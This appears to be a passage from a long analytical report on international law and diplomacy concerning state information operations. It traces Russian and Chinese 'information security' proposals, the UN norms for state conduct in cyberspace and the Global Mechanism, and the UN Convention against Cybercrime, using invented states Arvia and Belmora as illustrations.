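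This reading would help with the Austrian example, because a large, secret and well-timed campaign would be evidence of an aim beyond sowing distrust. It would probably exclude Arvia's single broadcast. Smulders accepts that states have not agreed on how to measure scale and intensity, so this part of the proposal describes what the law could become.

Smulders's proposal would set a lower threshold for elections than for less important matters, and would consider how vulnerable the target state is. That seems fair to a new democracy with few fact-checkers and a weak press, but it means the same campaign could be lawful against one country and unlawful against its neighbour, and a government could not easily tell in advance whether its campaign was lawful. Mohamed Helal objects more generally that nothing in the rule's history supports the broader definitions of coercion that some states and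 scholars now favour.

The dispute over propaganda is now mostly about what counts as "coercion". Costa Rica's 2023 position lists "subversive or hostile propaganda", the disputed phrase from the 1981 declaration, as a form of coercive behaviour, which is what the 1986 test prohibits. Governments could use a broad reading of coercion to justify blocking foreign news, much as they could have used a broad definition of propaganda. Russia and China already cite the 1981 declaration to support their claims to control information at home.

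Turning to the rule against intervention has still done some good. States of every political kind accept the rule, whereas they never all accepted a ban on hostile propaganda, and its requirement of coercion protects most open criticism. Austria, for example, expressly accepts that officials may criticise another country's human rights record on social media. The rule also covers the easier cases fairly easily, such as spreading a false polling date or calling for armed revolt.

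The law on harder cases is unlikely to become clearer while states mainly discuss hypothetical ones. O'Brien wanted lawyers to develop the law from real accusations and other states' reactions to them, but governments have been reluctant to call particular information operations unlawful. Smulders warns that other states could mistake this silence for acceptance.

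## The Russian and Chinese proposals on information security

The rule against intervention leaves most foreign propaganda lawful, and Russia has wanted stronger rules since the 1990s. It has proposed them at the United Nations, often with China, under the heading "information security". In these proposals, the term means protecting a state's networks and also shielding its society from harmful content. Western governments prefer "cybersecurity", which means protecting computers, networks and data, regardless of content.

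### Russia's letter of 1998

In September 1998 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General to warn of a new arms race. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998), Ivanov defines information wars as actions by one country "to damage the information resources and systems of another country" while protecting its own. He thought the effect of an information weapon might be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. Three years later, PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest* (2001), a Russian arms control publication, called his letter "the famous letter".

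Ivanov attached a draft resolution inviting states to define "information weapon" and "information war", and to consider a legal ban on developing, producing or using the most dangerous information weapons. By late October, according to a United Nations (1998) press summary, Russia's text asked about legal regimes to secure global networks and fight crime. The final version, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), asks only about "international principles". It also replaces "information weapon" and "information war" with "basic notions related to information security", and omits the comparison with weapons of mass destruction and a reference to non-interference in internal affairs.

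The General Assembly adopted this text without a vote on 4 December 1998 (United Nations voting record, 1998). Governments could easily accept it because it only asked for their opinions. But it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, where it has stayed, and later led to the expert groups that wrote the UN's cyber norms.

Ivanov's definition seems to cover attacks on computers but not attempts to change minds, although the letter doesn't explain what "information resources" are. Russia made the wider meaning explicit within a year. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015), published by the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group on digital rights, describes a list of threats that Russia sent to the UN in 1999. The list included the use of information "to undermine the political, economic and social system of other States" and "unauthorized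 transboundary influence through information". McKune traces this thinking to the generals of FAPSI, Russia's electronic intelligence agency. One of them, Vladislav Sherstyuk, was responsible for drafting the Doctrine of Information Security that Russia's president approved in 2000.

### The 2009 agreement

These ideas made little progress at the UN but did better in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a regional security body whose members were then China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. In June 2009 the members concluded the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, a treaty whose two annexes define its terms and describe the threats it addresses.

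The agreement defines "information war" as a confrontation between states in the information space. The aims it lists include damaging information systems and critical structures, undermining political, economic and social systems, and "psychologically manipulating masses of the population to destabilize society and the State". It is unclear whether one of these aims is enough to meet the definition. The "information space" covers all activity related to creating, transmitting, using or storing information, including its effect on "individual and social consciousness".

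The agreement defines "information weapons" as "information technologies, tools and methods used for the purpose of information warfare". The definition depends on purpose and is very wide. A computer virus, a television station or a mobile phone can be an information weapon if a state uses it to destabilise a neighbour. Because the definition relies on the term "information warfare", any doubt about what that term covers also applies to "information weapons".

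Harmful information is a separate threat, and it need not be part of a war. The agreement describes it as information harmful to other states' political, social and economic systems or their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". It comes in three forms:

- information "distorting the picture" of a state's political and social system, its policies, important political and social processes in the country, or its people's values
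- information promoting terrorism, separatism or extremism
- information inciting ethnic, racial or religious strife

This description does not require an intent to deceive. A distorted picture is presumably inaccurate, but the agreement does not specify who decides what is inaccurate, and the parties settle disputes only by consultation and negotiation.

The agreement's duties are weaker than its definitions suggest. The parties must cooperate against the listed threats, hold regular consultations and develop joint measures, including new international law to limit information weapons. They may withhold information if disclosing it could harm their national interests. No article requires a government to take a particular broadcast off the air. But the parties promise not to carry out "information attacks" on each other's information resources, which by 2009 included "information itself and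 its flows".

Six governments could agree on such loose terms because each worried about domestic separatists and foreign criticism, and none expected the others to use the definitions against it.

### One word for safety and security

The agreement is authentic only in Russian and Chinese. Russian normally uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both "safety" and "security", and Chinese likewise uses *anquan*. English speakers tend to use "security" for protection against an attacker and "safety" for protection against harm more generally, including accidents.

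The agreement uses "security" in the wider sense. It defines information security as a condition in which individuals, society and the state are protected from "destructive and other negative impacts", and its list of threats includes natural disasters that damage networks. A flood, a virus and a film that corrupts the young can all be threats to security as the Russian and Chinese words for it, *bezopasnost* and *anquan*, are used. English readers are more likely to take "information security" to mean technical protections such as passwords.

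The English phrase "information security" adds to the confusion because Western engineers use it too. They mean protecting the confidentiality of data (only authorised people can read it), its integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and its availability (authorised people can get it when they need it). Western definitions of cybersecurity usually rest on the same three properties.

The difference in vocabulary explains some misunderstandings, but probably not the policies. German and Spanish also use one word for both safety and security, but neither Germany nor Spain has asked the UN to protect a country's "spiritual environment", as Russia and China have.

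### Two texts in 2011

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a voluntary code of conduct, which appears in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011). They wrote it as a possible General Assembly resolution. States that joined would pledge not to "proliferate information weapons or related technologies" and to cooperate in curbing information that incites "terrorism, secessionism or extremism" or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". The code does not define its terms. Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan later became co-sponsors, according to Digital Watch's *International code of conduct for information security (updated proposal)* (2015).

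In *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict* (2015), Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, thought the choice of a voluntary code was clever. He pointed out that China and Russia had traditionally preferred binding treaties, but that American governments had become reluctant to sign agreements that need the Senate's approval.

Russia also published a full draft treaty that year, the *Concept of a Convention on International Information Security*. It keeps the 2009 definition of information war with few changes. At least in English translation, it now defines an information weapon as any technology, means or method "intended for use in information warfare", so a tool could count as a weapon before anyone had used it. The draft declares aggressive information warfare a crime against international peace and security.

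The draft's list of threats includes disinformation "or the concealment of information" if the aim is to harm a society's "psychological or spiritual state" or to erode "traditional cultural, moral, ethical, and aesthetic values". The draft does not define disinformation. Because it mentions aesthetic values, a government could in principle use it to object to foreign music.

Two duties in the proposed convention closely follow the 1981 declaration on intervention, which most Western states had voted against. Parties would refrain from using "insulting or hostile propaganda" to interfere in other states' internal affairs. They would also have a "right and duty" to act against untruthful or distorted messages that "could be considered" a means of interference. Another article would make each state responsible for its own information space, including the nature of the information in it. That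 article resembles the clause on state responsibility for the mass media that UNESCO dropped in 1978.

The draft also guarantees freedom of speech and forbids states from cutting off citizens' access to the information space. But it makes an exception for protecting "national and social security", the subject of most of the draft.

### Three acts under each vocabulary

Two invented neighbouring countries, Arvia and Belmora, show how much depends on the choice of terms. Suppose Arvian agents plant malware in Belmora's power grid. Arvian hackers also steal genuine cabinet minutes that record a secret grain sale, and an Arvian website publishes them. When Belmorans protest, Arvian television covers the protest accurately.

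| Act | Cybersecurity | 2009 agreement | 2011 draft convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in the power grid | Covered | Covered, as an information weapon or as cybercrime | Covered, as an attack on a critical structure |
| Leak of the genuine minutes | The theft only | The theft, and publication if it "distorts the picture" or belongs to an information war | The theft, and probably publication |
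| Accurate news report of the protest | Not covered | Covered if it "distorts the picture" | Covered if "distorted" and possibly a means of interference |

All three vocabularies cover the malware. It damages the integrity of the grid's control systems as soon as the agents install it, and also damages availability if the power goes out. The 2009 agreement lists breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability under cybercrime, and the preamble to the 2011 draft also mentions them. The Russian and Chinese vocabulary therefore includes nearly everything in the Western one.

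Stealing the minutes is a breach of confidentiality under any definition. Publishing them does no further damage to a computer, so it falls outside cybersecurity, although laws on official secrets may apply. Under the 2009 agreement, Belmora could argue that Arvia published the minutes to undermine its political system, since the definition of information war does not require falsehood. It would struggle to argue that its own minutes distort the picture of its politics. The 2011 draft makes its case against publication easier, because it would require states to try to criminalise the "unauthorized dissemination of information", whether true or false.

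The difference is clearest in the case of the news report. The report is accurate and no one has broken into anything, so on a fair reading neither Russian-backed text should cover it. But the Belmoran government would probably be the one interpreting the texts. It could call the report distorted because the camera showed the angriest part of the crowd, or because the station ignored a rally in the government's favour. The 2011 draft requires only that a distorted message "could be considered" interference, so Belmora would not have to prove that Arvia meant to interfere.

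### The 2015 revision

In January 2015 all six SCO members submitted a new version of the code in the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives* (2015). The two versions treat content and human rights differently.

| Subject | 2011 code | 2015 code |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hostile acts | No hostile activities, aggression or proliferation of "information weapons" | No activities that "run counter to the task of maintaining international peace and security" |
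| Interference | General respect for sovereignty and political independence | A specific pledge not to use networks to interfere in internal affairs or undermine stability |
| Content that states should help to curb | Incitement to terrorism, secessionism or extremism; anything that undermines stability or the "spiritual and cultural environment" | Incitement to terrorism, separatism or extremism; content that inflames ethnic, racial or religious hatred |
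| Right to seek and share information | "On the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations" | Subject to the restrictions allowed by the 1966 covenant |
| Rights online | No general statement | People's offline rights also apply online |
| Privacy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The new content clause is narrower, because states no longer promise to help suppress content that undermines a neighbour's stability or culture. The wording on undermining stability now appears in a pledge about states' own use of their networks, which threatens private speakers less. "Extremism" is still undefined, so a government can apply the term to peaceful opponents.

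The change to the rights clause also matters, at least on paper. Under the 2011 wording, a government could justify any restriction by passing a law. The covenant also requires the restriction to be necessary for a listed purpose, such as national security or public order. McKune still criticized the code for covering the permitted restrictions at length and the right only briefly. McKune suspected that the sponsors wanted to present their existing censorship as compatible with human rights law, and noted that the Human Rights Committee has warned states not to reverse "the relation between right and restriction".

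The sponsors may have dropped "information weapons" in response to an American objection that the 2011 clause ignored the technology's dual-use nature (the same software can serve civilian and military ends). Another possible reason, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Governance* (2015), is that powerful states were by then stockpiling software flaws that the clause might have covered.

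In *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction* (2015), Alex Grigsby, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubted that the changes to the code were meant for Western governments. He thought the likelier audience was developing and middle-income countries that wanted the internet's economic benefits but feared its disruptive power. The General Assembly has never adopted either version of the code, and UN expert groups only "noted" it in 2013 and 2015.

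### The 2023 convention concept

In 2023 Russia returned to the idea of a treaty with the *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, an outline of what a convention might contain. It is much shorter than the 2011 draft. Its co-sponsors included Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, but not China.

The concept does not define its terms, and it no longer uses the phrases "information war" and "information weapon". Its list of threats still includes information detrimental to a state's social foundations or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment", in almost the words of the 2009 agreement, but the information must now also threaten "the lives and safety of citizens". If negotiators read the "and" joining these two conditions strictly, the clause would exclude most news reports and most leaks.

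Russia's drafters cited earlier UN documents to show that states had already accepted most of the concept's provisions. They cited none for the item on harmful content. For the clause against "any smear campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda", they cited the preambles of two General Assembly resolutions from 2018 and 2020. Preambles state background and create no duties, so they are weak support for a binding rule.

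The concept improves on the codes' treatment of human rights by mentioning respect for private life twice, but its clause on free expression is looser than the 2015 version. It allows restrictions "in accordance with the legislation" to protect national security, public order, health or morals, and leaves out the covenant's requirement that restrictions be necessary.

Several provisions reflect Russia's situation. States could not accuse one another of cyberattacks without evidence, particularly to justify sanctions, or blame a state solely because an attack came from its territory. A UN body would verify compliance, but the concept leaves the body's design to the negotiations.

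The proposals have included fewer definitions as they have been aimed at more countries. Russia and its neighbours wrote their fullest definitions for a treaty among six governments, and Russia repeated most of them in its 2011 draft. The texts that the sponsors have since offered to the whole UN contain no definitions. This has probably made the proposals easier to support, while leaving the main dispute to be settled by whoever interprets them.

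### The case for the proposals

The sponsors' main argument is sovereignty. China has argued that states have jurisdiction over networks and online activity in their territory, may make internet policy to suit their own conditions, and must not use the internet to interfere in other countries' affairs. On this view, a government that may license television stations keeps its authority when the same programme arrives online.

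Russia and China also argue that a few Western countries and companies dominate the technology. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization agreement accuses some advanced states of deliberately hindering other countries' development, and lists hidden functions in exported equipment as a threat. Andrey Krutskikh, who represented Russia at a 2012 conference on telecommunications rules in Dubai, said afterwards that other countries should help build a new system instead of "attempting to preserve their present advantages".

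The complaint about dominance gained credibility in 2013, when the American contractor Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of US surveillance. His disclosures included a presidential directive on offensive cyber operations. Meyer was alarmed that the most serious operations it allowed could cause loss of life and significant damage to property. Like the complaints about Western news agencies in the 1970s, the complaint about dominance describes a real imbalance. But it supports rules on equipment, surveillance and the management of the internet better than rules on content, because a country can reduce its dependence on foreign software without suppressing foreign news.

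Third, Russia argues that only binding rules can prevent conflict. Ivanov wanted preventive measures before an information arms race began, and the 2023 concept refers to a "growing need" for a legally binding treaty. Russia has a point about enforcement, because a government that ignores a voluntary norm violates no legal obligation. But a binding rule needs clearer terms than a voluntary one, and the 2023 concept has fewer clear terms than Russia's earlier draft.

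### The case against

The United States and other Western governments rejected the 2011 code. According to Just Security, they thought it seemed to deny that existing international law applied to cyberspace, favoured more government control of the internet, and legitimised limits on free expression. In 1947, the American government had made the same objection about free expression to the Soviet draft on warmongering.

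Meyer found the code's wording so broad that a government might treat hosting an opposition group's website as "hostile" activity, or online subscriptions to a critical magazine as the proliferation of information weapons. It could also claim that almost anything undermines stability or the cultural environment.

McKune's deeper concern was the sponsors' purpose. All six governments already restricted political speech. McKune argued that they were using the code to build support for the view that a state may control any content in its territory, and so to change how human rights law applies online. McKune urged other governments to challenge the code openly, because the sponsors could present silence as consensus.

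Meyer was more critical of the West's response. The United States had called for agreed norms in May 2011, and China and Russia supplied a draft four months later. Meyer wrote that Western governments could "hardly object" to that and needed to offer a text of their own.

### Where Russia and China differ

Russia and China agree that states should control content within their borders, but they have focused on different things. Russia started the campaign, supplied most of its early vocabulary and has twice proposed a general treaty. Russia's texts draw heavily on arms control, referring to weapons, doctrines and military confidence-building measures.

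China has put more weight on the voluntary code and on sovereignty. It presented both versions of the code to the UN, and *China, Russia and Other Countries Submit the Document of International Code* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2011) called for further discussion leading to consensus. The code also helped China in disputes with Washington. McKune found that Chinese officials often cited it as evidence of good faith when other governments accused China of hacking.

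China may have supported the concept even though it did not co-sponsor the 2023 text. It may have wanted to avoid joining a short list of heavily sanctioned states or committing itself to a treaty with international verification. Still, Russia put forward its most ambitious text in twelve years without China, its only large partner in the earlier proposals.

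## The United Nations norms for state conduct in cyberspace

While Russia and China promoted their own texts, their diplomats also negotiated with Western governments in small UN expert groups. In 2015 one of these groups, whose 20 members included Russia, China and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should use computer networks. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. The experts still disagreed about whether to call their subject "cybersecurity" or "information security", so they chose a third term.

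Starting in 2004, the UN convened six expert groups and then two open-ended working groups, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Any UN member could join the working groups. Both kinds of group worked by consensus, so a single state could block a report.

| Years | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Experts from 15 states | No agreed report |
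| 2009–2010 | Experts from 15 states | A short report recommending talks on norms |
| 2012–2013 | Experts from 15 states | Agreement that international law applies, in particular the UN Charter |
| 2014–2015 | Experts from 20 states | The 11 norms |
| 2016–2017 | Experts from 25 states | No agreed report |
| 2019–2021 | Experts from 25 states | Guidance on carrying out each norm |
| 2019–2021 | Working group open to all states | A report reaffirming the norms |
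| 2021–2025 | Working group open to all states | A directory of contacts and a plan for a permanent forum |

### Why two groups failed

The first group met under a Russian chairman, Andrey Krutskikh. Its members could not agree whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. Some claimed that states should control content from abroad as a matter of national security, and others rejected this. They also disagreed on how to describe the military use of the technology. Anatoly Streltsov, a Russian official, later put more weight on a legal dispute over whether existing law was enough to regulate hostile uses. The first group therefore probably failed for more than one reason, including the disagreement over content.

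The 2017 talks failed mainly over how a state may respond to a cyber operation, including through self-defence, and over international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armed forces fight. Disagreement about online content played little part. Cuba's expert objected that the draft report equated malicious use of computers with an "armed attack", and that this would let powerful states respond with force and turn cyberspace into a theatre of war. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that states unwilling to say how the law applies seemed to think they could act without limits.

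The 2015 group had avoided an argument over humanitarian law by mentioning that law's principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction in its report without naming the law itself. In 2017 Western experts wanted to go further, and the compromise broke down.

The two disputes divide states differently. Austria and Poland accept that foreign disinformation can break the rule against intervention, which brings them somewhat closer to Russia's concern about content. But in July 2026 both joined 31 other states in a statement calling for more work on humanitarian law in cyberspace, a subject Cuba and Russia have been wary of.

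### The neutral term

Both sides accepted the term "information and communications technologies" (ICTs), which refers to equipment and services such as computers, phones and networks. A state can agree to discuss harmful uses of a network without deciding whether publishing a news report can be one of them.

The 2010 expert report recommended looking for ways to develop common terms and definitions, but no UN group has since produced an agreed glossary. The second working group's title, "security of and in the use of information and communications technologies", fits both positions. Security *of* the technology is roughly what Western governments mean by cybersecurity, while security *in its use* could include protecting people from what they read.

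The compromise mostly affects official texts. In speeches, European delegates still refer to "cyberspace" and Russian ones to "information space".

### The eleven norms

The norms are a form of definition by list, since they name particular acts and leave the general idea of security undefined. Brazil told the UN in 2026 that they had lasted because they focus on actions instead of specific technologies. Three of them show how this works:

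- **Critical infrastructure.** A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure, or impairs its service to the public, contrary to international law.
- **Use of territory.** A state should not knowingly allow others to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts involving these technologies.
- **Emergency response teams.** A state should not harm the systems of another country's authorised computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.

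The remaining norms include respecting human rights online, protecting supply chains, reporting software flaws responsibly and considering all relevant information before blaming another state for an incident.

The norm on emergency teams is the clearest of the three, because each government can say which teams it has authorised. For the norm on critical infrastructure, the 2015 report does not define the term, and the 2021 guidance lets each state decide what it includes. That norm also covers only acts that are already unlawful under international law, and states disagree about which acts those are. In the norm on territory, "knowingly" is hard to apply, because a government may have a warning about a server without proof of what the server is doing. Japan considers this duty part of binding international law, although the norm itself uses only "should".

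If Arvian agents planted dormant malware in Belmora's power grid, Belmora would call this an attack on critical infrastructure, but Arvia could answer that it had not damaged anything or interrupted the supply. No norm clearly forbids Arvian hackers from stealing Belmora's cabinet minutes. No norm forbids an accurate broadcast about the minutes either, and the norm on human rights would tend to protect such a broadcast, because it asks states to respect freedom of expression.

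### The split of 2018

After the failure in 2017, the United States and Russia each proposed a resolution to continue the talks. Russia's resolution created a working group open to every state, and the General Assembly adopted it by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The American resolution created another expert group and passed by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions. Many governments voted for both, so the UN ran two negotiations on the same subject at once.

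Russia's text listed most of the 2015 norms, with some changes. Its preamble also repeated the 1981 language on hostile propaganda and false news, which most Western states had opposed at the time. Russia's opponents complained that it was rewriting an agreed text. But many developing countries had never had a seat in an expert group, and now they had a chance to take part.

The UN's Open-Ended Working Group and its Group of Governmental Experts both reached consensus in 2021. The working group moved its disagreements into a summary that the chairman issued without asking for approval. The experts named international humanitarian law, which their earlier reports had not done, and noted that it applies only in armed conflict. They also described states' covert information campaigns as a growing threat. This brought content back into the discussion, but the experts adopted no norm against such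 campaigns.

The second working group finished in July 2025. Its final report, OEWG (2025), repeats that the 11 norms are voluntary and that more "could be developed over time". It does not explicitly mention humanitarian law. Digital Watch reported that many delegations were disappointed that references to this law were removed while minority proposals for a binding convention were kept. The group had also debated whether its mandate covered disinformation at all, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

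### A permanent forum

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly then set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, through resolution 80/16. It holds a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, and has two smaller thematic groups for more detailed work. All its decisions require consensus.

Its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. López intended to appoint the leaders of the thematic groups. Russia, China, Iran and Belarus wanted all states to agree on the appointments, while the European Union, the United States and Australia supported the chair, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The session ended without agreement on how to make the appointments or on an agenda.

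The first substantive plenary, from 20 to 24 July, adopted an agenda. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records that eight states had objected to accrediting certain outside organisations and would not withdraw their objections. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, López went ahead with appointments from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands, and most delegations welcomed them.

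China said the first thematic group had a broad mandate because states had been unable to agree on a narrower one. It objected to letting the chair pick the topics with the most support, arguing that this would turn consensus into "a certain kind of voting" (United Nations transcript, 20 July). The broad mandate had helped states finish the 2025 report, but they then had to argue about what the mandate meant before the group could start work. The group is due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026.

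### Content, sovereignty and a treaty

UNIDIR lists disinformation among the plenary's main concerns, and states from several political camps complained about it. Pakistan said that disinformation helps to start and prolong wars, and asked the Mechanism to examine how. Nigeria mentioned disinformation about elections. Iran accused the United States and Israel of "disinformation and cognitive operations" alongside military attacks. Romania complained of interference campaigns and, separately, of hostile cyber activity by groups under Russian control.

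None of them offered a definition, and an exchange between Ukraine and Russia showed why one would matter. On 21 July Russia called Ukraine a haven for hackers and online fraudsters. Ukraine replied the next day that the speech was attempted disinformation because it was overemotional, lacked factual references and left out well-known facts about the war (United Nations transcript, 22 July). Those criteria would also cover many other diplomatic speeches. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Ukraine then said that the International Criminal Court had issued warrants for the crime of aggression. The court's warrants against Vladimir Putin and other Russians are actually for war crimes and, in some cases, crimes against humanity, so Ukraine's claim was misinformation if the delegate simply made a mistake.

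China's state broadcaster, CRI (2026), reported in Hindi that China had submitted a position paper adding "digital sovereignty" to its older principle of cyber sovereignty. In its speech on norms, China asked for new ones on data security, supply chains, critical infrastructure and the effects of AI on cybersecurity, including safeguards for the most advanced AI models. It also wanted states to promise not to steal important data from each other's critical infrastructure, a kind of theft the 2015 norm does not mention.

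The transcript of the United Nations norms debate shows that most speakers wanted to carry out the existing norms before writing more. The Pacific island states were especially firm about this, since their small governments have few officials to spare for negotiating. Brazil thought states could do both. Iran wanted work on new norms to proceed at the same time, and Cuba wanted a binding treaty with permanent monitoring. The United States, which in 2011 had called for norms for state conduct in cyberspace, did not speak in the debate.

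Russia used its only speech in that debate to answer Ukraine, but elsewhere in the session its delegation emphasised the need for binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a report by NAIIS, a Russian information security association.

### Whether the norms changed conduct

The clearest practical result is a directory of contacts, which the second working group launched in 2024. Each participating government names diplomatic and technical officials whom others can reach during an incident. If one country's power grid fails, its engineers can contact their counterparts in another country without first deciding whether the failure was an attack, though the other country doesn't have to give a useful answer. Russia also supports the directory and wants to improve it.

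The norms have also given governments shared terms for accusing each other. In July 2026 Ukraine cited the norms on critical infrastructure and territory against Russia, and Russia replied that Ukraine had violated the agreed norms "in the most glaring manner", so neither side had to argue about whether the norms existed.

There is much less evidence that states have held back from attacks because of the norms. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed that year's report, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia, which denies such accusations, had belonged to the group that wrote the norm on critical infrastructure. In 2026 Ukraine reported Russian cyberattacks on its energy, transport and telecommunications systems, and Israel said that certain states were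 flouting the norms. Some governments may have called off operations because of the norms, but outsiders would rarely hear of this.

Governments can point to more implementation of the norms at home. The European Union published an account of its laws and institutions under each norm, and South-East Asian states wrote a checklist of practical steps. Albania presented its cybersecurity law as implementation of the norms, but the law also follows an EU directive that Albania has its own reasons to adopt as a candidate for membership. Tonga said that the foreign help it received after ransomware encrypted its health records reflected the spirit of the norms, though its partners might well have helped without them.

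Meyer wrote in 2015 that the expert groups' recommendations were still only proposals, and wanted Western governments to help turn them into commitments. Russia objects more strongly. *Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms.Irina Tyazhlova*, delivered at the second working group's sixth session, argued that voluntary rules could not regulate the field and that states should make a full set of rules legally binding. Russia's proposed rules began with each state's right to govern its "national information space" under its own laws.

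Ukraine answered this kind of argument in July 2026 by saying that the UN Charter is binding and Russia violates it anyway. That is a fair reply to the idea that states would obey a treaty, but a binding rule still gives the victim a legal claim, which a norm does not.

Russia's position also makes it harder to check whether states follow the voluntary norms. Tyazhlova called it unacceptable to impose reporting on states before they had taken on legal obligations, but regular reports would help show which governments comply. Israel argued that treaty negotiations would be premature while states lack broad agreement on key concepts. The permanent monitors that Cuba wants would need to know, for example, whether dormant malware counts as damage and whether a foreign news report counts as interference.

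## The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime

The UN norms for how states act in cyberspace are voluntary, but states went further on crime. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which will bind the states that ratify it once 40 have done so. Russia started the negotiations but came to object to the word "cybercrime", which the treaty uses in its title but never defines.

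### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, had already opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature in 2001. Its parties agree to make certain acts crimes, give their police powers to collect electronic evidence, and help with each other's investigations. More than 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines.

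Russia helped to prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it. It objected to Article 32, which in some circumstances lets investigators reach data in another country without asking that country's government. In Just Security, Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the convention's committee, doubts that this was the real reason. Seger notes that ministers of the G8, a group of large economies that included Russia, had agreed to the same provision in Moscow in 1999. Seger thinks Russia did not share the other members' views on controlling information and had little interest in effective cooperation. Seger is obviously attached to the older treaty, but the 1999 agreement weakens Russia's explanation.

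Russia had more success with a political argument. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) describes how Russia and China presented the Budapest Convention as a tool of Western interests, a view that appealed to many non-aligned countries.

### The dispute over the title

Russia at first used the word "cybercrime", which it later rejected. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, traces how Russia's wording changed. In July 2016, Russia showed foreign security chiefs a draft convention on combating "cybercrime". In Russian, the draft it sent to the UN in October 2017 was about "information crime". By December 2019, when the General Assembly voted for Russia's resolution to start negotiations, the subject had become "countering the use of information and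 communications technologies for criminal purposes".

Russia disliked the term "cybercrime" because it suggests hacking, and Russia wanted the convention to cover as many internet-related crimes as possible. Its 2017 draft even covered administrative offences.

Russia's opponents disliked the longer phrase for the same reason. A drug dealer who texts a customer uses communications technology for a criminal purpose, and so does someone who posts a comment that their government has outlawed, so the phrase itself puts almost no limit on what a treaty could cover. EU members, the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan voted against the 2019 resolution, then joined the negotiations to influence the result.

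A negotiating draft from 2023 (United Nations) printed both terms in square brackets wherever the subject came up. In July 2024 the committee's chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, proposed a compromise, set out in the UN Ad Hoc Committee's *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (2024). The title would use "cybercrime" and explain it in parentheses as crimes committed through an "information and communications technology system". The draft already defined such a system broadly enough to include any ordinary phone, so the explanation excluded very little.

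The first half of the final title is "United Nations Convention against Cybercrime". The second half refers to cooperation against "certain crimes" committed by means of technology systems, and to sharing electronic evidence of "serious crimes". According to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024), the chair added a semicolon between them on 8 August 2024, the day the committee approved the text. Because of the semicolon, neither half has to define the other. The committee also dropped a line from the chair's preamble that would have made "cybercrime" shorthand for all crimes committed through such systems.

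The treaty can work without a definition of cybercrime because its main duties depend on a list of offences and on the term "serious crime", which it defines.

### What fell out of the Russian draft

Russia submitted a new 69-page draft in July 2021. The Russian prosecutor general's office told TASS that the draft would counter criminal uses of cryptocurrency and the online trade in drugs and fake medical products, but the draft also covered a good deal of speech.

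| Subject | Russian draft, 2021 | Convention as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | Only if the intruder blocks, changes, destroys or copies information | Any intentional access without right, though a state may add conditions such as dishonest intent |
| Deception | Creating and using digital data "to mislead the user" | Fraud that causes a loss of property, and forging data for legal purposes |
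| Child sexual abuse material | Included | Included, along with grooming |
| Extremism | Included, with advocacy and justification of acts motivated by political or ideological hatred | Not included |
| Subversion | Incitement to subversive or armed activity | Not included |
| Terrorism | Included | Not included |
| History | Rehabilitating Nazism; justifying genocide or crimes against peace | Not included |
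| Drugs, arms, counterfeit medicines, copyright | Included | Not included |
| Suicide, and drawing minors into dangerous acts | Included | Not included |

The adopted list has eleven offences. Besides those in the table, it includes intercepting private data, disrupting data or systems, misusing hacking tools, sharing intimate images without consent and laundering the proceeds of crime. Seger writes that the core of the convention, including its offences and investigative powers, comes from the Budapest Convention.

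The row on deception matters most for disinformation. EU Cyber Direct's *Russia's Vision for a Cybercrime Treaty* warned that governments could use the offence Russia proposed against dissent or parody. Suppose an Arvian website reports that Belmora's government has sold its whole grain reserve, knowing that it sold only half. The website has used digital data to mislead its readers, which is all the Russian wording seems to require. Under the adopted article on fraud, a prosecutor would also have to show that somebody lost property and that the website dishonestly sought money or property, which would rarely be true of a political lie.

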